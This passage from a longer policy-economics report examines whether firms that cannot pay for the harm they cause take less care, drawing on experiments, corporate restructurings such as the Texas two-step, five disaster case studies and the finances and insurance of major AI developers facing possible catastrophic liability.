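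Another experiment, *Efficiency of Liability-Sharing Rules* (Jacob, Lambert and Garcia, 2022), did find that insolvency led participants to invest too little in safety. In the experiment, pairs of firms caused harm together and had limited funds to pay their shares of the damages. The better rule for dividing the damages depended on how solvent the two firms were relative to each other.

The experiments' results may differ partly because they tested different kinds of precaution. Participants in Angelova and colleagues' experiment paid to make an accident less likely, while those in Jacob and colleagues' experiment paid to make the harm smaller. Firms that are unable to pay have the least reason to take the second kind of precaution. However, the experiments differ in too many other ways to establish whether this explains the results.

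It is also unclear how far the participants' generosity would carry over to companies. Someone in a laboratory gives up a small sum to spare a stranger. A manager may feel the same reluctance to hurt people, but also has to answer to shareholders and compete with firms that spend less on safety.

### Arranging to have less to lose

Many firms can also arrange to own less in the place where the harm will occur.

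Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied diseases that appear long after a worker's exposure to a hazard. The damages can be very large, so a firm has a strong reason to avoid them, and the long delay gives it time to do so. It can, for example, leave the dangerous work to small, separate companies. Ringleb and Wiggins link changes in liability law in the early 1970s to a marked change in how quickly small corporations entered hazardous industries.

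Their evidence is about the number of companies and doesn't directly measure accidents. Small companies might have entered for other reasons, such as lower wages or new technology, and a small company could in principle be as careful as the large one it replaced. In the working version of their study, Alberini and Austin also found that small companies had not necessarily grown in number under strict liability, although they seemed to have taken on riskier work.

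The economist Gordon Rausser, one of van 't Veld's co-authors, describes the same behaviour in large firms. He says they put a hazardous process into a subsidiary with little money, or buy the product from an equally poor supplier, and expect that company to go bankrupt if there is an accident. This comes from a summary of a research grant, so it is better read as the motivation for the research than as a finding.

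The standard example is *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), in which a New York cab ran over a pedestrian. The cab's owner, William Carlton, had divided his fleet among ten corporations with two cabs each, and each cab carried only the $10,000 of insurance that the law required. The pedestrian argued that the fleet was really one business and that Carlton should pay. New York's highest court held that splitting the fleet was not enough to make him personally liable. The majority thought that if $10,000 was too little insurance, the legislature should raise the minimum.

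In *The Death of Liability* (1996), the American law professor Lynn LoPucki argued that large companies would also make themselves unable to pay for the harm they cause. They could pledge their assets to lenders, who are paid before accident victims, or hold their valuable property in one company and run the dangerous business from another. LoPucki expected liability to become ineffective throughout the economy as these arrangements became cheaper.

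James J. White, another law professor, replied that the accounts of large public companies showed no sign of the rise in secured borrowing that this would require. Steven Schwarcz argued that for most companies judgment-proofing would cost more than it saved, because lenders and other business partners would charge them more for it. White's evidence seriously weakens the prediction about secured debt. It weakens the one about subsidiaries less, because public accounts usually combine a parent with its subsidiaries and don't show transfers between them. Liability has plainly not died, since people still win large judgments against large companies thirty years later.

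Companies still look for ways to limit their liability, and the best-known recent attempt is the "Texas two-step". Texas law allows a company to split itself in two and decide which half gets which assets and debts. A company facing many lawsuits first puts them into one new company and its profitable business into another. The company with the lawsuits then files for bankruptcy, which usually stops the cases while a court works out a settlement.

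Johnson & Johnson did this in October 2021, when it faced tens of thousands of claims that its talcum powder had caused cancer. It moved the claims into a new company, LTL Management, which filed for bankruptcy two days later. Johnson & Johnson had promised to support LTL with up to about $60 billion. In January 2023, a federal appeals court ordered the case dismissed because, with that much money available, LTL was not in financial distress. LTL filed again with an offer of $8.9 billion, and a judge dismissed the second case that July.

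Johnson & Johnson tried again in 2024, this time in Texas, with a new subsidiary called Red River Talc. In March 2025, the judge rejected the proposed settlement, partly because of problems with how claimants had voted. The company said it would go back to fighting the claims one by one. In October 2025, a Los Angeles jury awarded $966 million to one woman's family, and the company said it would appeal.

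Other companies have had more success. Georgia-Pacific, a maker of paper and building products, moved the asbestos claims against it into a company called Bestwall in 2017. Courts in North Carolina let Bestwall's bankruptcy go ahead, and it was still delaying lawsuits in 2025.

Johnson & Johnson was never judgment-proof, since it could have paid far more than it offered. Its talc cases also came decades after many of the decisions about what to sell, so they aren't evidence that the two-step made the company less careful. The danger is to future decisions, because a firm that expects to leave its liabilities behind has less reason to avoid them. Courts disagree about the two-step, so firms still have some reason to hope it will work.

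### Harms larger than any in the data

The harms in these studies are small compared with a catastrophe. A leaking fuel tank costs about $125,000 to clean up, and even an average Superfund site costs less than many companies earn in a year. The studies give fairly good reason to think that firms take less care when someone else will bear the loss, but they are a poor guide to how much less care a firm would take if it could cause harm worth a thousand times its assets.

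A firm with no parent company, insurer or regulator might behave much worse than the 5% to 9% from the Bestfoods study suggests. The Bestfoods decision removed only one source of payment, the parent company, and only when the subsidiary had run out of money. Regulators could still order cleanups at working plants.

Researchers also can't solve this by waiting for better data, because serious accidents are rare. Suppose that being unable to pay doubles a plant's yearly chance of a serious accident from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. To detect that reliably by counting accidents, researchers would need more than 20,000 years of plant records for each group, firms that can pay and firms that cannot. They can sometimes study precautions instead, as Akey and Appel did, but only if they know which precautions work.

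Managers may also respond differently to the risk of an accident that would destroy the firm than to the risk of an ordinary loss. They might be more careful than the model predicts, because they would lose their jobs and reputations as well as the shareholders' money. Or they might give the possibility little thought, since it has never happened to them and they face ordinary costs every month. We can't tell which from fuel leaks and landfill waste, because most of the firms that caused them fully expected to be in business the following year.

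## Who paid when disasters exceeded a company's means?

Disasters that cost more than a large company can easily pay are too rare for statistical studies, but court records and company accounts show who paid for some of them. The table compares five of these disasters.

There is no agreed measure of the harm, so the second column lists deaths and any recorded claims, awards or payments. The monetary figures depend on local law and wages. They can also depend on how much money the company had, because people settle for less when they doubt they could collect more.

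| Disaster | Recorded harm | The company's means | What victims and governments received | Who bore the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhopal gas leak, 1984 | More than 5,000 deaths; India claimed $3.3 billion | Indian subsidiary with assets of about $63 million; American parent | $470 million, paid in 1989 | Victims and the Indian state |
| Deepwater Horizon oil spill, 2010 | 11 deaths; cost BP $65.8 billion by the end of 2017 | $16.8 billion profit in 2009; up to $700 million of cover from its own insurer | Payments from 2010, still continuing in 2025 | Other companies paid a small part |
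| Fukushima nuclear accident, 2011 | ¥11.55 trillion in compensation by April 2025 | ¥188.9 billion of indemnity cover | Payments from 2011, still continuing | State-backed funding covered nearly all of it |
| Lac-Mégantic rail disaster, 2013 | 47 deaths; Quebec sought C$409 million from one company | Railway sold for $15.85 million; little insurance | C$460 million fund, complete in December 2015 | Other companies accused of responsibility |
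| PG&E wildfires, 2015–2018 | $19.57 billion in awards to fire victims alone | Bankrupt in 2019; shares worth about $37 billion in 2025 | 71.25% of each award, paid by October 2026 | Victims |

### Lac-Mégantic: a small railway and its richer co-defendants

In July 2013, a train carrying crude oil derailed and exploded in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, killing 47 people and destroying the town centre. The operator, Montreal, Maine & Atlantic Railway, filed for bankruptcy about a month later. The American Bankruptcy Institute reports that a buyer paid $15.85 million for the railway, less than a twentieth of the settlement fund the victims eventually received. The railway had too little insurance to cover the difference.

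Most of the money came from other companies that lawyers had sued over their connection to the oil or the train. Insurance Journal's *Lac Megantic Train Crash Victims’ Fund to Begin Payments without CP Rail* (2015) names Irving Oil, Shell, ConocoPhillips and General Electric among the contributors. About 25 accused companies joined the settlement, according to The Canadian Press' *Quebec judge signs off on $450 million settlement fund for Lac-Megantic victims*. Canadian Pacific, a much larger railway, was the only accused company that offered nothing. Quebec was suing it for C$409 million at the time.

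The fund reached C$460 million in December 2015. Richter Advisory Group (2015), which monitored the Canadian bankruptcy, said that about C$114 million would go to the families of the dead. That is roughly C$2.4 million for each person killed, before legal fees. The American judge praised the speed of the case (Bangor Daily News, 2015), although families had waited almost two and a half years.

Governments also had claims on the fund because they had paid for much of the emergency response and cleanup. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *MM&A Railway Proposes Payments to Victim Fund* describes an earlier proposal that would have given governments C$123 million and the families of the dead C$77 million. Even without a bailout, then, a state can end up competing with victims for the same limited money.

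The settlement worked because many solvent companies had some connection with the train and chose to pay rather than go to trial. If the railway had been carrying its own cargo in its own wagons, victims might have had nobody else to sue.

### Bhopal: a subsidiary with few assets and a parent abroad

In December 1984, poisonous gas escaped from a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India. It reached more than half a million people, and the official death toll exceeds 5,000, according to DW's *India*. The factory belonged to Union Carbide India Limited, in which the American company Union Carbide Corporation held a 50.9% stake.

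India passed a law that let its government sue on behalf of all the victims. A New York court sent the case back to India, where the government claimed about $3.3 billion. In February 1989, the parent agreed to settle everything for $470 million, and it paid on time.

The Supreme Court of India's *Union of India & Ors. versus M/s. Union Carbide Corporation & Ors* (2023) explains why the court had approved a settlement so far below the claim. The company's Indian assets were worth only about 1 billion rupees, or $63 million at the settlement's exchange rate. To collect more, India would have had to ask American courts to enforce an Indian judgment. Indian law imposed a stricter form of liability than American law, so the company could have argued that enforcement would violate its right to due process. Meanwhile, survivors needed medical care and money to live on.

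Bhopal is therefore not a clear case of a company being unable to pay. The subsidiary couldn't pay, but no court ever decided how much the parent owed, and nobody tested whether the parent could have paid $3.3 billion. The victims' problem was that the money was in another country and partly protected by the legal separation between parent and subsidiary.

The settlement also set the amount before anyone knew how many people were hurt. The court had assumed about 3,000 deaths and 50,000 minor injuries. The government later counted 5,295 deaths and 527,894 minor injuries. Divided equally among those people, the $470 million would come to about $880 each.

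In 1991, India's Supreme Court held that the government would have to make up any shortfall. It also told the government to buy medical insurance for about 100,000 people who might fall ill later. The government never did, and in 2023 the court called this gross negligence.

By then, the government was seeking more money from the company. Its 2010 petition asked for over $1 billion, while the state of Madhya Pradesh and some interest groups argued for $8.1 billion, according to The Open University's *Bhopal 2023*. The government wanted to add to the settlement without setting it aside. The court refused because a settlement must either stand as agreed or be set aside for fraud, which the government had not alleged. A lawyer for victims' groups did allege fraud, but the court rejected the argument.

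The court also didn't accept that the fund had run short. Interest and a rising dollar had allowed the government to distribute about 30 billion rupees from a fund that started at 7.5 billion, and 500 million remained unspent. The government said it had spent another 49.5 billion rupees on relief and rehabilitation, and the court left that expense with the state.

### PG&E: victims as shareholders

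Pacific Gas and Electric, or PG&E, supplies electricity to much of northern California. It filed for bankruptcy in January 2019 after a series of wildfires linked to its equipment. California courts can make a utility pay for property damage from such fires even if it wasn't negligent.

PG&E agreed to pay more than $25 billion in all. The American Bankruptcy Institute reports that insurance companies and governments were paid entirely in cash. A trust for people who had lost homes or relatives was supposed to receive $13.5 billion, partly in PG&E stock, so their compensation depended partly on the recovery of the company that had harmed them.

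The recovery was slow at first. By the end of June 2021, the trust had paid out only $436.4 million. It had to be cautious with early payments because it didn't yet know how many claims it would approve or how much its shares would sell for. The shares were trading at around $10 that summer, and they needed to reach about $14 for the trust to be worth the promised amount, according to United Policyholders, a group that helps people with insurance claims.

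The Fire Victim Trust raised payments from 30% to 45% of each approved claim in early 2022, and to 66% in 2024, after it had sold the last of its shares. The final figure is 71.25% (Fire Victim Trust, 2026). The trust has awarded $19.57 billion and paid $13.96 billion, and it will make no further payments. Its claimants include victims of a 2015 fire, who waited eleven years to learn what share of their award they would receive.

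The $5.6 billion shortfall arose even though PG&E still had assets. In June 2025, outside investors held shares worth $37.2 billion, as PG&E (2026) told regulators. The bankruptcy plan had limited what PG&E owed the victims, so later growth in its value went to shareholders. A plan that promised full payment might have left the company unable to borrow, which would have helped nobody. But the outcome shows that a company can prosper while its victims remain partly unpaid.

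### Fukushima: unlimited liability with public money

In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Japanese law doesn't limit a nuclear operator's liability, so the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), was liable for the full damage, but it needed public money to pay.

TEPCO's *Records of Applications and Payouts for compensation of Nuclear Damage* (2025) puts the compensation at about ¥11.55 trillion by April 2025, roughly $80 billion at that year's exchange rate. By April 2026, TEPCO had received ¥11.48 trillion in grants from a public body created to support it, according to its notice *Financial Assistance from the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation*. An indemnity contract, the closest thing to insurance in the company's published totals, had provided another ¥188.9 billion, less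 than 2% of the compensation.

Although TEPCO calls the payments grants, the government expects to recover the money over time. The Japan Times (2018) describes the scheme as interest-free loans backed by ¥13.5 trillion in government bonds. Taxpayers bear a cost even if the government recovers all the money, because it could have charged interest or spent the money on something else. They also bear the risk that the government won't recover it.

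This arrangement produced far more compensation than the victims could have got from a bankrupt TEPCO. By 2018, about half of the payments had gone to residents for mental anguish and half to businesses. But some people spent years in court, and the first awards became final only in 2022, when Japan's Supreme Court upheld them eleven years after the accident. The Sun Malaysia's *Japan's top court orders damages for Fukushima victims in landmark decision* reports that these awards totalled ¥1.4 billion for about 3,700 people, or around $3,300 each.

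Another group of evacuees settled for an undisclosed sum. Adnkronos' *Fukushima N-Plant Evacuees Settle with TEPCO* reports that their leader, Seiichi Nakate, called it far from enough and said they had accepted because they "cannot endure any more exhaustion". Even when a rescue ensures that the defendant has money, claimants may still have to fight for it.

### Deepwater Horizon: a company that could pay

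In April 2010, an oil well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico blew out. The explosion killed 11 workers on the Deepwater Horizon rig, and more than three million barrels of oil flowed into the sea over nearly three months.

BP could have tried to pay much less than it did. The U.S. Code limited liability for an offshore facility to the full cost of removing the oil plus $75 million for everything else, such as lost income and damaged wildlife. A public fund, the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, could pay claims above the limit (Federal Register, 2014). The limit doesn't protect a company that was grossly negligent, but proving that BP was would have taken years of litigation.

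Two months after the blowout, BP promised not to use the limit. The White House's *Fact Sheet* records that BP also agreed to put $20 billion over four years into an account for claims. BP later pledged income from several of its Gulf oilfields as collateral. A court eventually found that BP's gross negligence had caused the spill.

BP's 2015 settlement with the federal government and five Gulf states came to $20.8 billion, including $8.1 billion for damage to natural resources, more than a hundred times the $75 million limit. BP's parent company guaranteed the payments owed to the federal government, so they did not depend on the subsidiary that had drilled the well. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. and Five Gulf States Reach Historic Settlement with BP* also lists much smaller sums from others. The rig's owner, Transocean, paid $1.4 billion in penalties, and a company with a 10% stake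 in the well settled for $90 million.

By the end of 2017, the spill had cost BP $65.8 billion before tax, about four times its 2009 profit. Insurance contributed little. BP's cover was limited to $700 million and came from an insurer it owned, according to Business Insurance's *BP can tap captive for $700M in loss of rig* (2010). A payout from such an insurer mostly moves money within the same group.

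The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Once mired, BP on firmer ground* (2010) gives several reasons why BP survived. The company had little debt, and its other businesses were expected to bring in $26 billion of cash the following year. It also cut its dividend, borrowed, and sold more than $21 billion of assets.

BP could also spread the $65.8 billion over many years. In 2025 it was still paying $1.2 billion a year towards the settlement, as its finance chief says in MarketBeat's *BP Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*. A company that earns money every year can pay much more over 15 years than it could raise in a month, as long as the disaster doesn't destroy its business.

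BP's ability to pay still had a limit. In the summer of 2010, some banks and lawyers thought the spill's total cost could approach $200 billion, which might have bankrupted the company. At the end of 2019, when BP had recovered from the worst of the spill, its net assets were about $101 billion.

### How an expected rescue weakens caution

TEPCO and PG&E supply electricity to millions of people, so their governments had a strong reason to keep them running. Nobody depended on Montreal, Maine & Atlantic in the same way, and another owner could take over its track. A company that knows it is essential may expect help after a disaster and so take less care beforehand, a problem economists call moral hazard.

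A rescue's effect on a company's incentive to be careful depends on whom it protects. If the state compensates victims but lets the company fail, shareholders still lose their whole investment, and the company has as much reason to be careful as it would without a rescue. Shareholders have less to lose if the state keeps the company in business and lets them keep part of its value.

In the earlier example, a firm with $10 billion could cause $100 billion of harm. Under strict liability, it spends $23.0 million a year on care, and its yearly risk of an accident is 1 in 1,000. If its shareholders expect to keep half their money after an accident, it behaves like a firm with $5 billion, spending $16.1 million, and the risk doubles to 1 in 500. If they expect to keep nine-tenths, it spends nothing, and the risk is 1 in 100.

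Expecting a rescue can also make a rich firm less careful. Suppose a firm has $100 billion and could pay for all the harm, but expects the state to cover half. It would cut its spending on care from $46.1 million to $39.1 million, which would double the risk of disaster from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000.

Lenders also have less reason to insist on safety if they expect the state to prevent a default.

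In principle, a government can keep the electricity on without protecting investors by taking over the company, cancelling the old shares and selling the business. It could announce this policy in advance, but investors might not believe it, because after an accident officials want compensation to start quickly and the power to stay on, and supporting the existing company may be the easiest way to get both. TEPCO's shareholders lost heavily after 2011, but their shares still trade on the Tokyo Stock Exchange.

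In 2019, California created a fund to help utilities pay for later wildfires. The fund started with a $2 billion loan from the state, which it has repaid. By June 2025, it had received $9.3 billion from three utilities and about $4.2 billion from charges on their customers (California Wildfire Fund, 2025). Because the utilities supply most of the money, the fund resembles shared insurance more than a gift from taxpayers. It could still make utilities less careful if a careless utility can draw on it without paying more than a careful one.

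None of these five cases provides direct evidence that managers spent less on safety because they expected a rescue. TEPCO's managers may instead have underestimated the chance of such a large tsunami. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing what managers expected before the accident, and they have little reason to admit afterwards that they were counting on public money.

### What the cases cannot prove about deterrence

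A list of disasters leaves out the disasters that liability prevented. If the threat of lawsuits led a hundred other oil companies to maintain their wells properly, those wells wouldn't appear in the table. The five cases were also chosen for their contrasts, so they can't show how often governments rescue companies or what share of their losses victims usually recover.

BP's gross negligence is consistent with Shavell's model, even though the company was rich enough to pay $65.8 billion. The model predicts that firms with more to lose will have fewer accidents, but not necessarily none. A single spill can't show whether liability has a large effect, a small one or none.

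The railway's case is just as hard to interpret, because a small company with little to lose may also be short of money for maintenance.

The amount a company eventually paid also doesn't show how much liability it expected when it decided what to spend on safety. Before April 2010, nobody at BP could have known that a blowout would cost $65.8 billion, but they could have read that the law limited damages to $75 million unless an exception applied. If they had that figure in mind, BP's later decision to give up the limit helped the victims but came too late to make the well safer.

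## How far could harm from advanced AI exceed what its developers can pay?

BP survived an oil spill that cost it $65.8 billion, and at least one developer of advanced AI now holds much more cash than that. Whether such a company could pay for a disaster it caused depends on the disaster's size and how much of the company's wealth survived it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the clearest view of these finances because it had to publish a prospectus before selling shares to the public in November 2026.

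### What the developers have

At the end of September 2026, Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Its IPO raised roughly $79.4 billion more, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports, and a group of technology companies agreed to buy another $26 billion of shares privately. The total is about $237 billion, minus whatever the company has spent since September.

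Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026). Anthropic also reported a net loss of $104 billion for those months, most of which was an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares. Its operations lost $567 million in the third quarter.

Alphabet, the parent of Google, is richer still. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) finds that at the end of June only Google and Berkshire Hathaway, among non-bank companies, had larger cash reserves than Anthropic. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, estimated in mid-2025 that Alphabet and Meta each had net assets and yearly revenues in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and market values above a trillion. Even so, Meta was trying to raise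 up to $95 billion by selling shares in October 2026, according to Arizona Daily Star's *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026).

SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, raised $85.7 billion in June 2026 at a valuation of about $1.77 trillion. OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors that September at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, Bloomberg reported. According to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*, OpenAI's losses grew in the second quarter, while Anthropic made a small operating profit.

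### Why a valuation is not money for victims

Anthropic's market value, the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares, rose from about $1.5 trillion to about $2 trillion on its first day of trading. This increase didn't give the company more money to spend, because a company receives money from its shares only when it sells new ones. Anthropic received $79.4 billion from selling new shares, which is about 4% of $2 trillion.

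To raise much more money after causing a disaster, Anthropic would have to find people willing to buy its shares. Share prices can fall quickly even when nothing terrible has happened. In October 2026, some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, after the company gave them some financial details. A catastrophe caused by Claude would presumably lower its valuation much further.

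BP paid for its spill partly by selling oilfields, which were worth roughly as much after the accident as before. An AI developer has less to sell. Trout notes that most of the smaller developers' assets are either intangibles, such as algorithms and brands, or their employees' knowledge. California doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so the best engineers could leave within weeks. There might be no buyer for a model that had just killed people. But a developer that kept the customers for its other products could still pay out of later earnings, as BP has.

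### Who else would claim the cash

Anthropic has also promised far more money than it has. By the end of September 2026, it had committed to $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) adds that this total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion the company may have to pay under agreements with no fixed amount.

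Many of the contracts are hard to escape. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic will pay Google $111 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $31 billion "regardless of actual usage". He also notes that Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade. Lenders therefore already have to consider that Anthropic might default even without a catastrophe. Understanding AI expects the company to meet its commitments easily if revenue keeps growing fast, but thinks it could struggle if demand levels off.

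If the company failed, suppliers could claim for the payments they had lost, and they would normally rank alongside accident victims as ordinary unsecured creditors. Suppose Anthropic caused $125 billion of harm and went bankrupt with $237 billion in cash and no other assets. If the victims were the only creditors, they would be paid in full. If Google, Amazon and Microsoft also claimed their $252 billion, every creditor would get 63 cents on the dollar. If suppliers claimed the whole $895.4 billion, that would fall to 23 cents.

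The last figure is a worst case, because suppliers could rent the computers to somebody else, and the law would usually reduce their claims accordingly. But re-renting them would bring in less if the catastrophe had also scared other companies away from AI.

The commitments matter even if the company never goes bankrupt, because it raised much of its cash to spend on computing. More money would be available to a victim who sued in 2026 than to one who sued after several years of heavy spending and disappointing sales. After those years the developer would also have less to lose, and Shavell's model predicts that a firm with less to lose will cut back on safety.

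### How much insurance they have

Insurance adds very little to these sums. In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had only about $300 million of cover for new AI risks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* cites another person familiar with the policy who said the amount was much lower, though everyone agreed that it fell far short of what the lawsuits against OpenAI might cost.

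Settling an ordinary commercial dispute can cost more than the $300 million of insurance cover that OpenAI reportedly has. Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit, and Semafor reports that some of the money would come from Anthropic's own funds.

OpenAI was considering self-insurance, which means setting aside some of its own money for future claims. It had raised about $60 billion from investors at the time. A reserve would help the company pay quickly, but it wouldn't increase the total available to victims, because the money already belonged to OpenAI. If the company went bankrupt, the reserve could even go to other creditors unless it was held somewhere they couldn't reach.

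Kevin Kalinich, who works on these risks at the insurance broker Aon, said that insurers didn't yet have enough capacity to cover companies that provide AI models. He was particularly worried about a mistake that caused losses everywhere at once. Insurers can pay for one burnt house because thousands of other policyholders had no fire that year, but a flaw in a widely used model could harm many of an insurer's customers on the same day.

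Anthropic similarly warns in its prospectus that a catastrophic incident could exceed what any one insurer, and perhaps the whole insurance industry, could cover, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Anthropic adds that it may be unable to insure some AI liabilities "on commercially reasonable terms, or at all". In its summary of risks, the company also warns that its "contractual protections and insurance may be insufficient", according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

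Prospectuses usually list every danger a company's lawyers can think of. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* cites Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, who says that long lists are common. The passage is therefore poor evidence that a catastrophe is likely, but it is better evidence about insurance, since Anthropic knows what insurers have been willing to sell it. Moran reports that advocacy groups are already suing Anthropic and other developers, accusing them of knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm.

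For smaller losses, Trout says that insurance brokers expect existing policies to cover most of the AI accidents seen so far, such as a chatbot giving a customer false information, although some insurers have begun to exclude such accidents.

### How large the harm could be

Nobody knows how much damage an advanced AI system might do, so writers use figures from other disasters, as Friedman does with Hurricane Katrina and the coronavirus pandemic.

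The US National Hurricane Center estimated Hurricane Katrina's damage at $125 billion in 2005 prices, or more than $200 billion today. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers published the $16 trillion estimate for the pandemic in October 2020, when they still had to guess how it would end. Nearly half of the total was lost economic output, and the rest was the value they placed on early deaths, lasting illness and poor mental health.

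A court wouldn't order a developer to pay the full $16 trillion for a similar pandemic, because American courts seldom award damages for purely economic losses. But the deaths and illnesses alone would come to trillions of dollars.

If an AI system contributed to the deaths of one million people, and its developer owed $10 million for each death, the total would be $10 trillion.

The $10 million is close to what US regulators use as the value of a statistical life, the amount they assign to preventing one death. They infer it from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average.

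If OpenAI could turn its whole $1.4 trillion valuation into cash, it would cover 14% of the $10 trillion. The entire US property and casualty insurance industry, which also insures companies against lawsuits, had a surplus of about $1.1 trillion by Trout's figures. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Weil, who favours strict liability for AI developers, also uses the example of a million deaths. He concludes that compensation on this scale would bankrupt the developer and exceed any plausible insurance policy.

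Courts don't normally calculate damages for a death the way regulators do, and awards may be much lower. Families in the Lac-Mégantic settlement received roughly C$2.4 million for each person killed. At that rate, damages for a million deaths would come to C$2.4 trillion, or about US$1.7 trillion, still more than OpenAI's valuation.

The table shows how much of each harm three different sums could cover if no other creditor had a claim on the money.

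| Harm | OpenAI's reported insurance ($0.3 billion) | Anthropic's cash (about $237 billion) | OpenAI's valuation ($1.4 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the Deepwater Horizon spill to BP, $65.8 billion | 0.5% | All | All |
| Hurricane Katrina, $125 billion | 0.2% | All | All |
| One million deaths, $10 trillion | 0.003% | 2.4% | 14% |
| Coronavirus pandemic in the US, $16 trillion | 0.002% | 1.5% | 9% |

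A company's valuation does more to make it careful than to compensate victims, because shareholders in a $2 trillion company can lose $2 trillion whether or not anyone else receives it. By the formula in the earlier worked example, a strictly liable developer with $237 billion to lose would run 42 times the efficient risk of a $10 trillion disaster, and one with $2 trillion to lose would run five times that risk.

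Liability explains only part of the lower figure. If customers would abandon the company after a disaster, its shareholders would lose most of that $2 trillion even without a lawsuit.

### Trout's test

Trout asks whether AI developers are judgment-proof. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that helps insurers price AI risks and could benefit if the law made developers buy insurance. He finished the research before joining, and the company didn't fund it.

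He asks whether each developer could pay $20 billion, rather than guessing how much harm AI might cause. He chose that amount because it seems to be the most that any company can insure commercially, even by combining several policies. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could almost certainly pay it. He thinks a sudden bill of that size would plausibly bankrupt start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere.

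OpenAI and Anthropic were harder to classify. In mid-2025, neither seemed likely to have $20 billion to spare, but both might have raised it from investors. Trout warns that investors could also have panicked and tried to sell.

He considers xAI safer, partly because Elon Musk, the world's richest man, was backing it. That reason is weak because limited liability protects Musk's own fortune, so victims would depend on whether he chose to pay.

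Trout's figures are already out of date. He put Anthropic's annualised revenue at about $2 billion and its valuation at about $60 billion. By September 2026, the company had more than $120 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it now easily passes his $20 billion test. But $20 billion is less than a sixth of the damage from Katrina and one five-hundredth of the cost of a million deaths, so a company can pass the test and still be unable to pay in full for any of the larger disasters.

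Trout and Weil had argued that inability to pay would be the industry's main problem, but Trout later concluded, to his surprise, that competition does more harm. As evidence that developers neglect rare catastrophes, he points to reports of rushed safety tests and to OpenAI's decision to disband its team for controlling future superhuman systems. Both fit his explanation, but they also fit the theory that developers neglect disasters they could never pay for.

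He also asks readers to imagine that OpenAI and xAI had to hold $20 billion in cash at all times, or even $80 billion, in case of an accident. He thinks Sam Altman and Musk, who run the two companies, would not behave much differently. His intuition is reasonable if they care more about winning the race than about losing $80 billion. But we can't infer from it what they would do if they expected to pay for $10 trillion of harm, because no one has that much to set aside.

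### How narrow is the gap?

The best reply to these worries is that most accidents will be far smaller. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* argues that most AI incidents, such as an AI agent making unauthorised payments or a robot injuring workers, could be severe without being catastrophic. Alphabet and Anthropic could each pay for almost any accident of this kind. Even a disaster as expensive as Deepwater Horizon would use up less than a third of Anthropic's $237 billion.

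On this view, inability to pay is mainly a problem for smaller developers. Trout estimated in mid-2025 that Cohere had annualised revenue of about $100 million and Mistral about $30 million. A lawsuit could bankrupt a company of that size but have little effect on Alphabet's finances. A small company can't usually afford to train the most powerful models, which limits the harm it can do, but the cost of training a model with any given ability has tended to fall.

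The risk is harder to contain when a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers set during training), because anyone can then run and modify the model, and the developer can't recall the copies. More people may use a free model without bringing its developer any more money, so the possible harm can grow without adding to the funds available to pay for it.

Weil thinks a court could plausibly hold the developer liable if someone used a modified version of its model to hurt people. He doesn't think victims could sue the developer if the release merely helped competitors catch up and one of them then rushed out a dangerous product. His example of such a release is Meta's Llama 3.1, so the problem isn't limited to small companies. He also warns that a judgment may be hard to enforce against a foreign developer with few assets in the victims' country, much as India found with Union Carbide.

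The largest developers may well be able to pay for nearly every accident they cause and still bear only a small part of the risk they create. Suppose a company with $237 billion has a 1-in-100 chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm, and a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion. It could pay in full after about 99% of its accidents. But the expected harm each year is $100 million from the smaller accident and $1 billion from the larger one, and the company's expected payments are only about $124 million, or roughly a ninth of the total.

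## What can damages not reach, however rich the company?

A developer with $10 trillion could pay for a million deaths at $10 million each, so in principle a rich enough developer could pay even very large damages. Other losses would go uncompensated however rich the developer was. Extinction is the clearest example, but courts also leave out part of the loss when a single person dies.

### When nobody is left to sue

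After human extinction there would be no claimant, defendant or court. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil groups extinction with other harms he calls "practically non-compensable". These include disasters that stop the legal system from working, and disasters that cost more than a company and its insurers could pay. A richer defendant would help only with disasters of this last kind.

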